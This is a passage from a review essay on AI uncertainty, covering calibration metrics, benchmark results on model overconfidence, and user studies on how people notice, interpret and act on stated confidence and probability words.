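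Asking a model the same question ten times varies its words but not its *weights*, the numbers it learned in training that determine its output. Other weights might have fitted the training data almost as well and produced different answers. In principle, Bayesian inference accounts for this uncertainty by giving every weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The exact calculation is infeasible for large networks, and Rudner and Toner note that approximations lose the guarantee of accuracy.

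In an October preprint, Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, offer a new approximation. They start from the trained weights and look for the few combined changes to them, or "directions", that would worsen the fit to the data most sharply. Along each direction they assume a bell curve centred on the trained weights, with this variance:

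variance = 1 / (β × λ + 1/σ₀²)

Here λ is the curvature of the model's error in that direction, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and β sets how much weight the data get. The researchers draw many slightly altered networks from these curves, run each on the same input, and use the spread of the outputs as an interval. They add directions until their 90% intervals contain at least 90% of held-out values.

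Their main finding is about β, which grows with the number of training examples under the standard Bayesian rule. This shrinks the variance and tends to make the intervals too narrow. With β fixed, two directions were enough for a simple curve with 50 training points, while the standard rule needed 31. When predicting the strength of concrete with a network of about a million weights, the fixed version needed three directions, while the standard version's 90% intervals contained only about 60% of the true values even with 50 directions. These coverage figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers measured coverage on the same held-out values they used to choose the number of directions. They would need a fresh set to test whether the intervals hold up elsewhere.

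The model closest to a chatbot that Edeling and Coveney tested is a small language model, with 1.6 million weights, that writes descriptions of molecules as strings of characters. The original model wrote 8,692 chemically valid strings out of 10,000. The fixed version wrote 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three. Edeling and Coveney treat this as a test of sensitivity, since the original model was already reasonably calibrated, and suggest trying language models adapted to particular tasks next. Highfield (2026), a co-author of Coveney's, also says in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false statements.

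### Scoring the numbers

Once the right answers are known, researchers can score a stated probability whatever its source. The *Brier score* compares each stated probability p with the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and averages the squared differences:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p equals q, so a model can't improve its expected score by overstating or understating its confidence. The q(1 − q) term remains even when the stated probability is exactly right, so the Brier score reflects how hard the questions are for the model as well as how well calibrated it is.

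*Expected calibration error* (ECE) isolates calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

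The result depends partly on where the bins begin and end. Suppose that a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its score depends on what confidence it attaches to them:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every answer | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for five answers, all right; 30% for five answers, one right | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

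For the last row, the Brier score is (5 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.7² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.09. The ECE is 0.10 because the confidence is ten points too low in one bin and ten points too high in the other.

Like the system that gave every outage 43%, the constant 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the four wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes this limit for any model that always states its overall accuracy. A regulator who required only a low calibration error would prefer the constant 60% to the mixed figures in the last row, although the mixed figures are far more useful to someone deciding which answers to check.

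*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) covers 554 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a task with images. GPT-4.1 got 296 (53%) right, but its token probabilities averaged 97%. The researchers then applied *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They used a constant of 16.5, which is large enough to turn 97% into about 55% in a choice between two options. This lowered the average to 53%, almost exactly matching the accuracy. But the AUROC was 0.64 before the correction and 0.62 after it, so the corrected figures were no better at picking out the wrong answers. The ECE was still 0.16, because confidence remained too high for some answers and too low for others, even though these errors cancelled out in the average. Asking the model for its confidence gave similar results, with an average of 55% and an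 AUROC of 0.65.

### Tests where the answer is on a list

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required the model to imagine a physical scene or do exact arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for a fact that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

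Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both scoring 0.103 (lower is better). Five of the 15 models did worse than the baseline, which represents someone who guesses and admits it, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but its tie with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places is weak evidence for that. The five models that did worse than the baseline are better evidence that accuracy does not ensure good calibration, since several of them were reasonably accurate.

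On the "unknowable" questions, the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but were right considerably more often than that. They were underconfident by this measure, although the answer options may also have hinted at the correct answers.

The newest frontier model in these tests is OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. In October, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*) tested it on 172 questions from Spain's entrance examinations for specialist medical training and on 70 patient descriptions, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. GPT-6 Sol wrote out its probabilities. The researchers compared it with "decision models" such as Jev 1.13, a new kind of system that returns a probability for each listed option without writing any text. They also used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in this way.

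On the examination questions, GPT-6 Sol was right 99.4% of the time and had an ECE below 0.02 in both Spanish and English. In English, Jev's average confidence and accuracy were both 91.9%. On the 52 patient cases whose correct diagnosis was among the options, GPT-6 Sol averaged 81% confidence and was right 77% of the time. Jev averaged 66% confidence and was right half the time, and Microsoft-Decision-1, another decision model, averaged 73% confidence and was right 40% of the time. Although both tasks come from the same medical specialty, a hospital that checked Jev only on examination questions would have had no warning that it was overconfident on patient cases.

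GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence also separated the answers more likely to be right from the rest. It stated at least 90% confidence in 23 of the 52 diagnoses, and all 23 were right. With so few cases, the true success rate could be as low as 86%. Jev stated at least 90% confidence in 13 diagnoses, of which 11 were right. The examination questions are public and 60 of the 70 patient descriptions came from published reports, so some models may have been trained on them and could do worse on new patients.

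In the other 18 cases, the correct diagnosis was missing from the options, yet in six of the nine set-ups at least one wrong choice still got a probability of 90% or more. When the researchers added "None of the above" to the list, GPT-6 Sol never chose it, and GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases.

### Open answers and numerical ranges

People mostly ask chatbots questions without supplying a list of answers. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six frontier models on 41 such questions, asking each question three times. Each model searched a folder of invented financial documents, then gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The table compares two of these models' results with those from the medical test.

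| Task | Model | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examination, in English (Madrid-García and colleagues) | GPT-6 Sol | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 91.4% | 97.7% |
| Diagnosis from a list that includes the truth (Madrid-García and colleagues) | GPT-6 Sol | 81.4% | 76.9% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 70.3% | 63.5% |
| Open questions, relevant documents only (Sánchez) | GPT-5.6-sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
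| | Claude Fable 5 | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Open questions, full folder (Sánchez) | GPT-5.6-sol | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 88.2% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 of its answers in the easier condition, including the 21 that were marked wrong, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the number. Fable 5's figures varied more and were somewhat informative. With the full folder, it gave no confidence for four answers, all marked wrong, so its average in the table leaves them out. Of the answers it put at 90 or above, 89% were right, compared with 65% of those it put between 80 and 89.

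These gaps are probably somewhat too large, because the marking program rejected some correct answers for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Under the original marking, 72% of the six models' wrong answers in the full-folder condition had a confidence of 80 or more. Under a provisional correction, the share fell to about half. The exact amount of overconfidence is therefore uncertain, but confident errors were common under both of Sánchez's markings.

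Sánchez found that different companies' models made overlapping errors, which limits the benefit of consulting several of them. Of the questions that at least one of the six models got wrong, 47% were missed by a majority under the original marking and 14% under the corrected marking. Agreement between two chatbots is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, though how much weaker depends heavily on the marking.

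Calibration looks much worse on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, about three quarters of which require a written answer instead of a choice. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the test asks each model for its confidence and computes a calibration error that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. In the first results, models were right less than 10% of the time and had calibration errors above 80%. A table dated February 2026, in a copy of Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34% and 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 32% and 49% for GPT-5 Pro.

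Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 also did best on *ConfidenceBench*. The contrast is partly due to how the organisers chose the exam's questions. They accepted a written-answer question only if several leading models of the time failed it, and even a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident if it is scored only on questions it got wrong. Later models were not part of that selection, but they may share some of the older models' errors. Faulty answer keys also make models look more overconfident. The Wikipedia copy cites an investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam is good evidence that models state high confidence on questions beyond their ability, but a poor guide to how often they do so in ordinary use.

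Models do worse with ranges than with single figures. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked several models for 99% intervals around rough numerical estimates, but the intervals contained the true value only 65% of the time. The paper suggests that the models behave as if they drew on only the middle of the range of possibilities. A conformal adjustment raised this share to 99%, so a developer with suitable past cases can correct the intervals without retraining the model.

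Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, found the same difference between estimates and ranges. They had models play panels of experts and estimate how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The average estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 percentage points and had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 points. But the ranges that the simulated experts called plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The prompts asked for a plausible range without specifying a percentage, so the models never claimed that their ranges would contain the true value at a particular rate. An engineer who read such a range as a 90% interval for the repair time would still underestimate how often repairs could run long.

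### Confidence in words

Intelligence agencies attach a fixed range of probabilities to each phrase they use to express uncertainty. Liu and Cohan tested whether language models use phrases such as "I think" in a similarly stable way. Each model could have its own meanings, so "perhaps" could mean 90% as long as it always did. For 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they computed the average confidence that went with each phrase, measuring confidence by the agreement among repeated samples.

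The meanings of the phrases shifted with the subject. GPT-5's average confidence for each phrase, measured on one set of questions, was off by 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for new questions from the same set and by 0.26 for questions from other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases all went with much the same confidence, which leaves less room for error and tells the reader less. Several models ranked their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that order came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for one open model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For a model like this, whether a sentence is hedged tells the reader something, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" tells them much less.

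Newer models seem to give verdicts that are more consistent with their stated confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined models that grade other models' texts, and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent in this way than their predecessors. A model can still be overconfident even when its verdicts match its stated confidence.

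A model might also have to put another program's figures into words, for example when a chatbot explains a risk score to a patient. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested this step on its own. Nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4, received a hundred sampled probabilities for an event such as a flood or a cancer. They chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. Using a stronger phrase for a lower value counted as an error.

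The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input again, but their phrases often did not follow the order of the numbers. This happened considerably more often with phrases for the certainty of a prediction than with phrases for the likelihood of an event, a distinction ODNI and PHIA require analysts to make. Giving the models the summary figures, rather than having them work these out from the samples, did not solve the problem. For a fixed scale like ODNI's, a developer could avoid this particular error by having ordinary software look up the phrase for each number, provided the number is right.

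## Do users notice the qualifiers and understand them as meant?

A correct qualifier is useless if readers skip over it or take it to mean something else. Researchers need different tests for these two failures. They could find out whether the engineer noticed "43% likely" by tracking eye movements, logging clicks or asking afterwards what was on the screen. They would have to ask what the figure is a percentage of to find out whether the engineer understood it, and people give surprisingly different answers to that kind of question.

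### Eyes, memory and clicks

Most direct measurements of attention test a notice simpler than a qualifier, a label saying that an AI system wrote or edited the text. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of people reading short news articles, some with a label at the top. They recruited 40 people on a research campus and told them to read the label before the article. Six still said afterwards that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. Members of the public, who get no such instruction, would probably miss it more often.

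The remaining participants looked at the page about a fifth longer when it had a one-line label than when it had a detailed paragraph. Prajod and colleagues suspect that the short label made readers wonder what exactly the AI tool had done and search the article for clues. A bare "70% confident" might have the same effect. But the eye-tracking figures cover the whole page, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the label itself. In another eye-tracking experiment, *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), readers who believed that health advice came from AI concentrated on the advice more than on the label. There seems to be no comparable study of uncertainty statements in chatbot answers, so nobody knows what share of users look at them.

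Recall tests are cheaper, but some people say they remember a label they were never shown. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured how often this happens in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a card before the conversation and a banner during it, both saying that the content was AI-generated. In that group, 97.8% remembered the label, but 29.5% of the people who were shown no label also said they remembered one. If people who overlook a label say yes at the same rate, correcting for this barely changes the 97.8% figure. The correction matters much more for a less prominent notice. If half of users said they remembered it, only about 29% would have noticed it.

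Nearly everyone noticed the label identifying the chatbot as an AI, but it didn't make the chatbot less persuasive, probably because at least 98% of each group already knew they were talking to one. A longer card that also revealed the chatbot's instructions to persuade people roughly halved its persuasive effect. A notice apparently affects people only if it gives them new information. Uncertainty bounds have an advantage here because they can vary from answer to answer.

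Users are more likely to miss small notices. For *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), researchers put ads in chatbot answers and marked them with a disclosure modelled on Google's sponsored search results. Of 60 participants, 4 clicked on the disclosure, 27 noticed it but didn't click, and 29 didn't notice it.

Many interfaces put the details behind a link, and most people don't open it. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google puts above some search results. Rates were higher but still low in the laboratory user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), where participants clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references and held the pointer over about 22%, more than for any other system tested. If a developer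 puts the competing hypotheses behind a "Learn more" button, most users will probably never see them.

Layout can change how often people open sources. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In its own experiment, the documents opened beside the claim instead of on another website, and about two-thirds of participants opened all of them. But the participants' task was to judge whether claims were true, and someone looking for a quick answer may not be trying to do that.

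Clicks are an imperfect measure of attention, because people who click may be curious rather than doubtful, and people who don't may already have seen enough. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared several ways to present sources. Participants clicked least (0.32 times on average) when they could preview a source by pointing at it, and most (0.85 times) when they had to expand a list. In the logs of an AI tool for scientists, analyzed in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), the click-through rate was 5.5% for reports that another model rated as good and 3.8% for those it rated as poor. If people clicked mainly to catch errors, one would expect a higher rate for the poor reports.

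### What people say they notice

Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked its output at least sometimes. This doesn't strictly contradict the 1% click rate, since a person can check an answer by running another search, but the researchers didn't observe anyone checking.

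Respondents also marked which phrases in sample notices they found helpful. They liked reminders to check the results and disliked statements that AI makes mistakes, which most already believed. Kelley and colleagues therefore advise developers against repeating vague warnings to regular users. Several respondents asked for something closer to an uncertainty bound, such as how often the AI is wrong and on which subjects.

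People are poor judges of how much a warning influences them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate from 1 to 5 how much disclaimers influenced their opinion of short texts. The average rating was 3.26 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. Todkar nevertheless infers "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring familiar banners, from ratings of 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 without one for texts about AI. That difference is far too small to support the claim, and since participants rated even a missing disclaimer as moderately influential, their ratings can't measure attention.

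Forcing people to acknowledge a warning does not always change what they do. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment with 669 writers, some of whom saw a pop-up warning that AI might distort their text and had to dismiss it twice. These writers edited the AI's version no more often than the others did. In the three experiments in *Always Check Important Information!*, the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people judged AI-generated scientific text.

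### Seeing the same warning every day

*Habituation* is a declining response to something a person encounters repeatedly. A rule that attaches a qualifier to every answer risks causing it, but the experiments on AI labels were too short to detect it. Participants in the eye-tracking study mentioned the problem when they compared long disclosures to cookie banners.

The best evidence comes from computer security. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined brain imaging with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined with repetition and partly recovered overnight. It declined much less when the warnings changed in appearance. In a second experiment, people saw privacy warnings as they installed apps on their phones over three weeks. They heeded the warnings less and less, but the decline was again smaller when the warnings'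 appearance varied.

Clinicians get many warnings too. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Clinicians may have read the alerts they overrode, and many alerts don't matter for the patient concerned. But frequent irrelevant alerts give clinicians a reason to stop reading them.

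An uncertainty bound could avoid this problem if it varied with the difficulty of the question. The figures GPT-5.6-sol gave in Sánchez's test were consistently high, so they wouldn't avoid it. Changing their colour or position might attract attention again, but it wouldn't make them more informative.

### What does "85% confident" mean?

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how chatbot users understand confidence. The team, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were regular AI users in the United States.

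The interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. The mock-ups showed confidence as a label, a percentage or a phrase such as "reliable sources agree". All the interviewees wanted to know how confident the system was, and several would have used this to decide how much to check themselves. But they disagreed about what confidence meant, and some switched between meanings within one interview. The table applies these meanings to an invented answer of 20 equally long sentences.

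| Reading of "85% confident" | What the reader would expect |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 85 in 100 such answers are right, but this one could be entirely wrong |
| The share of the text that is right | Seventeen sentences are right and three are wrong |
| Fidelity to a source | About 17 sentences match the source, which may itself be wrong |
| Proof of checking | The system has already verified the answer, so the reader needn't |

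Only the first interpretation matches the usual meaning of calibration. The last is the most dangerous, because it leads users to take a statement of doubt as a reason not to check. One participant said that a very confident answer meant the system had "double-checked", "so I wouldn't need to do that".

People can also misread weather forecasts because they don't know what the percentage refers to. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked people in five cities what such a forecast meant. Some thought it would rain for 30% of the day, others over 30% of the area. New York was the only city where a majority chose the standard meaning, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow.

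In the survey, 79% of respondents said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, along with comparing several chatbots. People more often searched online, looked at the chatbot's sources or read what others had written. Perhaps many don't think to ask for a rating, or see little point in asking a system they doubt to grade itself. Either way, developers can't assume that users will ask for a qualifier if the chatbot leaves it out.

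In the experiment, each participant spent at least 30 seconds studying one screenshot of a right or wrong answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator, and some had only source icons. Others showed high or low confidence with a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase alongside source icons. Participants then rated the answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

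The indicators had small effects. People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence signal at 3.77 on average and those with a low-confidence signal at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. By coincidence, right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a randomly assigned signal affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Taken literally, "30% confident" means that an answer is more likely wrong than right. But across the different forms of the low-confidence signal, the average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so people still leaned towards thinking the answers accurate.

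No indicator format was clearly better than the others on perceived accuracy. Labels and source icons produced slightly more trust in the chatbot than percentages did, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. More trust isn't necessarily better when many of the answers are wrong, so this difference doesn't show that labels work better.

The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After this, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while people who had seen a right answer trusted the chatbot almost two standard deviations more than those who had seen a wrong one. Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge a system by its accuracy. This conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't make the indicators useless, because participants who had been told the truth no longer needed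 a probability. Outside an experiment, users often don't learn whether an answer is right before they have to act, if they learn at all.

Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a high-confidence signal and 0.41 among those who had seen a low one. People apparently lose more trust in a chatbot when a confident answer fails, although some of the gap may reflect higher trust at the start.

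Participants didn't have to act on the answer, and they couldn't click "Learn more" because the chatbot was only a picture. The ratings also can't show whether people overlooked the signal, misread it or saw no reason to believe it. The study is therefore strong evidence that a brief confidence signal changes first impressions only a little, but weaker evidence about why.

### The gap between what models know and what readers think they know

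Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' judgments with models' internal probabilities. They showed each of 301 participants 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants never saw the internal probabilities. Some questions came from a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and others were short-answer trivia questions.

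In a second experiment, the researchers made the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" regardless of their internal confidence, with a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers understood the order of the phrases, and their confidence rose with each level, but it also rose with longer explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a short one had 34, and an answer with only the statement of confidence had 9. Across the three models, readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers do not treat as a real difference.

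This is a problem for the requirements because qualifiers make answers longer. Three paragraphs on competing hypotheses might make an answer look thorough and raise users' confidence in the first hypothesis. Steyvers and colleagues tested the length of explanations, not qualifiers, so this possible effect still needs to be tested.

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right, but the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers selected questions to cover all levels of model confidence, including many on which the model was unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions explains the poor AUROC less well, because readers could have ranked the answers correctly while overestimating all of them.

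When the wording matched the model's confidence, readers were better at judging which answers to believe, and their estimates came closer to the models' true accuracy. Both results come from a simulation, since no group read explanations that always matched. The researchers reanalysed the second experiment using only the responses in which the phrase happened to fit, with "not sure" for internal probabilities below one threshold and "sure" for those above another. They chose the thresholds by optimisation but report that the result doesn't depend much on them. A live test could turn out better, because readers might learn over 40 questions that the phrases are worth attention, or worse, if they got used to them.

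The paper dates from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated its experiments with current models. Two related studies from 2026 point in a similar direction, though neither tested stated uncertainty. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* found no evidence that the style of an explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. Newer models may also write explanations that convey more of their uncertainty, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

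### Words or numbers

People agree fairly well on the average meaning of most probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a synthesis of 20 studies and 52 expressions in which different populations broadly agreed on nearly all of them. The main exception was "possible", which Kent refused to put on a scale. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several studies and puts "very likely" at 85%, which fits both the American range for that phrase and the British range for "highly likely". It puts "possible" at 46% and "not possible" at 10%, although a writer may mean zero by "not possible".

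Readers differ widely in how they interpret the same qualifier. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also attach a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a common event, and when it describes a severe event rather than a milder one that is equally frequent. A "possible" failure of a hospital's power supply may therefore sound more likely than a "possible" failure of its website, even if the writer had the same probability in mind.

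Readers can misread probability terms even when a published scale defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines "very likely", for example, as a probability of more than 90%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how readers in 24 countries, using 17 languages, understood sentences from IPCC reports. Readers consistently placed the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range next to each term brought their estimates closer to the intended meaning.

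Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, similarly tested ODNI's terms with 924 people. When the text gave only the phrase, readers' interpretations agreed with the official meaning 32% of the time. When the text added the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", agreement rose to 66%. Putting the same ranges in a table that opened with a click, or in a box that appeared when readers pointed at the phrase, made no substantial difference. This fits the evidence on links and suggests that a chatbot should put the number in the sentence.

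Some developers try to choose better words instead. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches a model's confidence to phrases using the average meanings of 35 expressions from an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). The average reader would understand roughly what was meant, but readers who interpret the phrases very differently would still misunderstand.

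The reader may also be another AI system, for example when a chatbot summarises a report for an official. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites evidence that models interpret probability words broadly as people do, but that prior beliefs about a statement distort models' interpretations much more than people's. A summary could therefore change a probability even if the original report stated it correctly.

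### How people misread ranges

Scientists misread confidence intervals too. *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey in which 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval. All six were false, but each group accepted more than three on average. The researchers did hardly better than first-year students who had not yet taken a course in statistical inference. One false statement was that the true average had a 95% probability of lying inside the particular interval shown, an interpretation that requires a credible interval.

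That mistake is often harmless, because the two kinds of interval can be nearly identical when there is plenty of data. Confusing the range for an average with the range for a single case, as someone might in the repair example, does more damage. In an experiment for *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) showed people a correct graph of either a confidence interval for an average or a wider range for individual outcomes. Those who saw the confidence interval overestimated how much a treatment would help and were willing to pay more for it.

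People without scientific training sometimes don't see a range as uncertainty. Savelli and Joslyn (2013) tested temperature forecasts in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations*. When a drawing showed the range in which a single temperature would probably fall, some people took its ends for the day's high and low. An engineer could similarly misread "2 to 11 hours" as meaning that the first services will return after 2 hours and the last after 11, when the range describes how long a single repair might take.

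## Do users act on stated uncertainty, and do they decide better?

A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", can change what users do and still leave them with worse decisions. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and a user who rejects an answer finds the right one elsewhere 40% of the time. Without hedges, the user accepts 85% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With a hedge on every answer, the user accepts 70% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones. The user ends up with 76 right answers without hedges and 70 with them.

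| | No hedge | Hedge on every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 68 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Answers rejected | 20 | 35 |
| Right answers found after a rejection | 8 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 70 |

With the hedge, the user accepted 9 wrong answers instead of 12 but also rejected 12 more right ones, and made 6 fewer correct decisions overall. On average, rejecting a wrong answer gains 0.4 of a correct decision and rejecting a right one loses 0.6, so the net effect is 3 × 0.4 − 12 × 0.6 = −6. A researcher who measured only overreliance would see it fall by a quarter and call the hedge a success.

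A simple measure of selective reliance is the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Here the gap is 25 percentage points with or without the hedge. The user became more cautious but no more selective. Accepting every answer would produce 80 correct decisions, more than in either column of the table, and perfect selectivity would produce 88.

The outcome also depends on how well the user can do without the chatbot, so a hedge that harms a novice could help an expert. With the same acceptance rates, the hedge would improve decisions if the user found the right answer more than 80% of the time after rejecting the chatbot's answer.

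To judge a qualifier, researchers need to know how often people accept right answers, accept wrong ones and make correct final decisions. Many experiments don't measure all three. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts studies of AI errors by whether they examined scepticism, checking or reliance. One of these studies measured whether people used an answer that an AI-generated customer profile had invented, to a question that nobody could answer from the data.

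### The early experiments

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested confidence scores from a well-calibrated model. In the study, 72 online workers predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they judged 40 more, each time making their own prediction before choosing between it and the model's. They gained five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. Half saw how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people.

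Participants who saw the model's confidence figures adopted its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people without the figures deferred about equally at every level. But seeing the figures did not make final decisions significantly more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate even on the cases it was least sure about. Those cases were usually difficult for people too, so they rarely had a better answer. When the model was confident, participants usually agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few decisions. The experiment had only 36 people in each half, so it could have missed a small improvement.

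Better accuracy doesn't prove that users are accepting a model's correct predictions and rejecting its wrong ones, either. Zhang and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people 51%. People's decisions became more accurate when they were given information about the model, but this was because they accepted more of its predictions, including the wrong ones. When a model is that much more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them trust it more will improve their results.

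In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested verbal hedges in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. Participants answered medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine built on a language model. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Hedges that didn't use "I" had a weaker effect. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes the result as a fall in acceptance "without improving accuracy", which contradicts the original paper's abstract.

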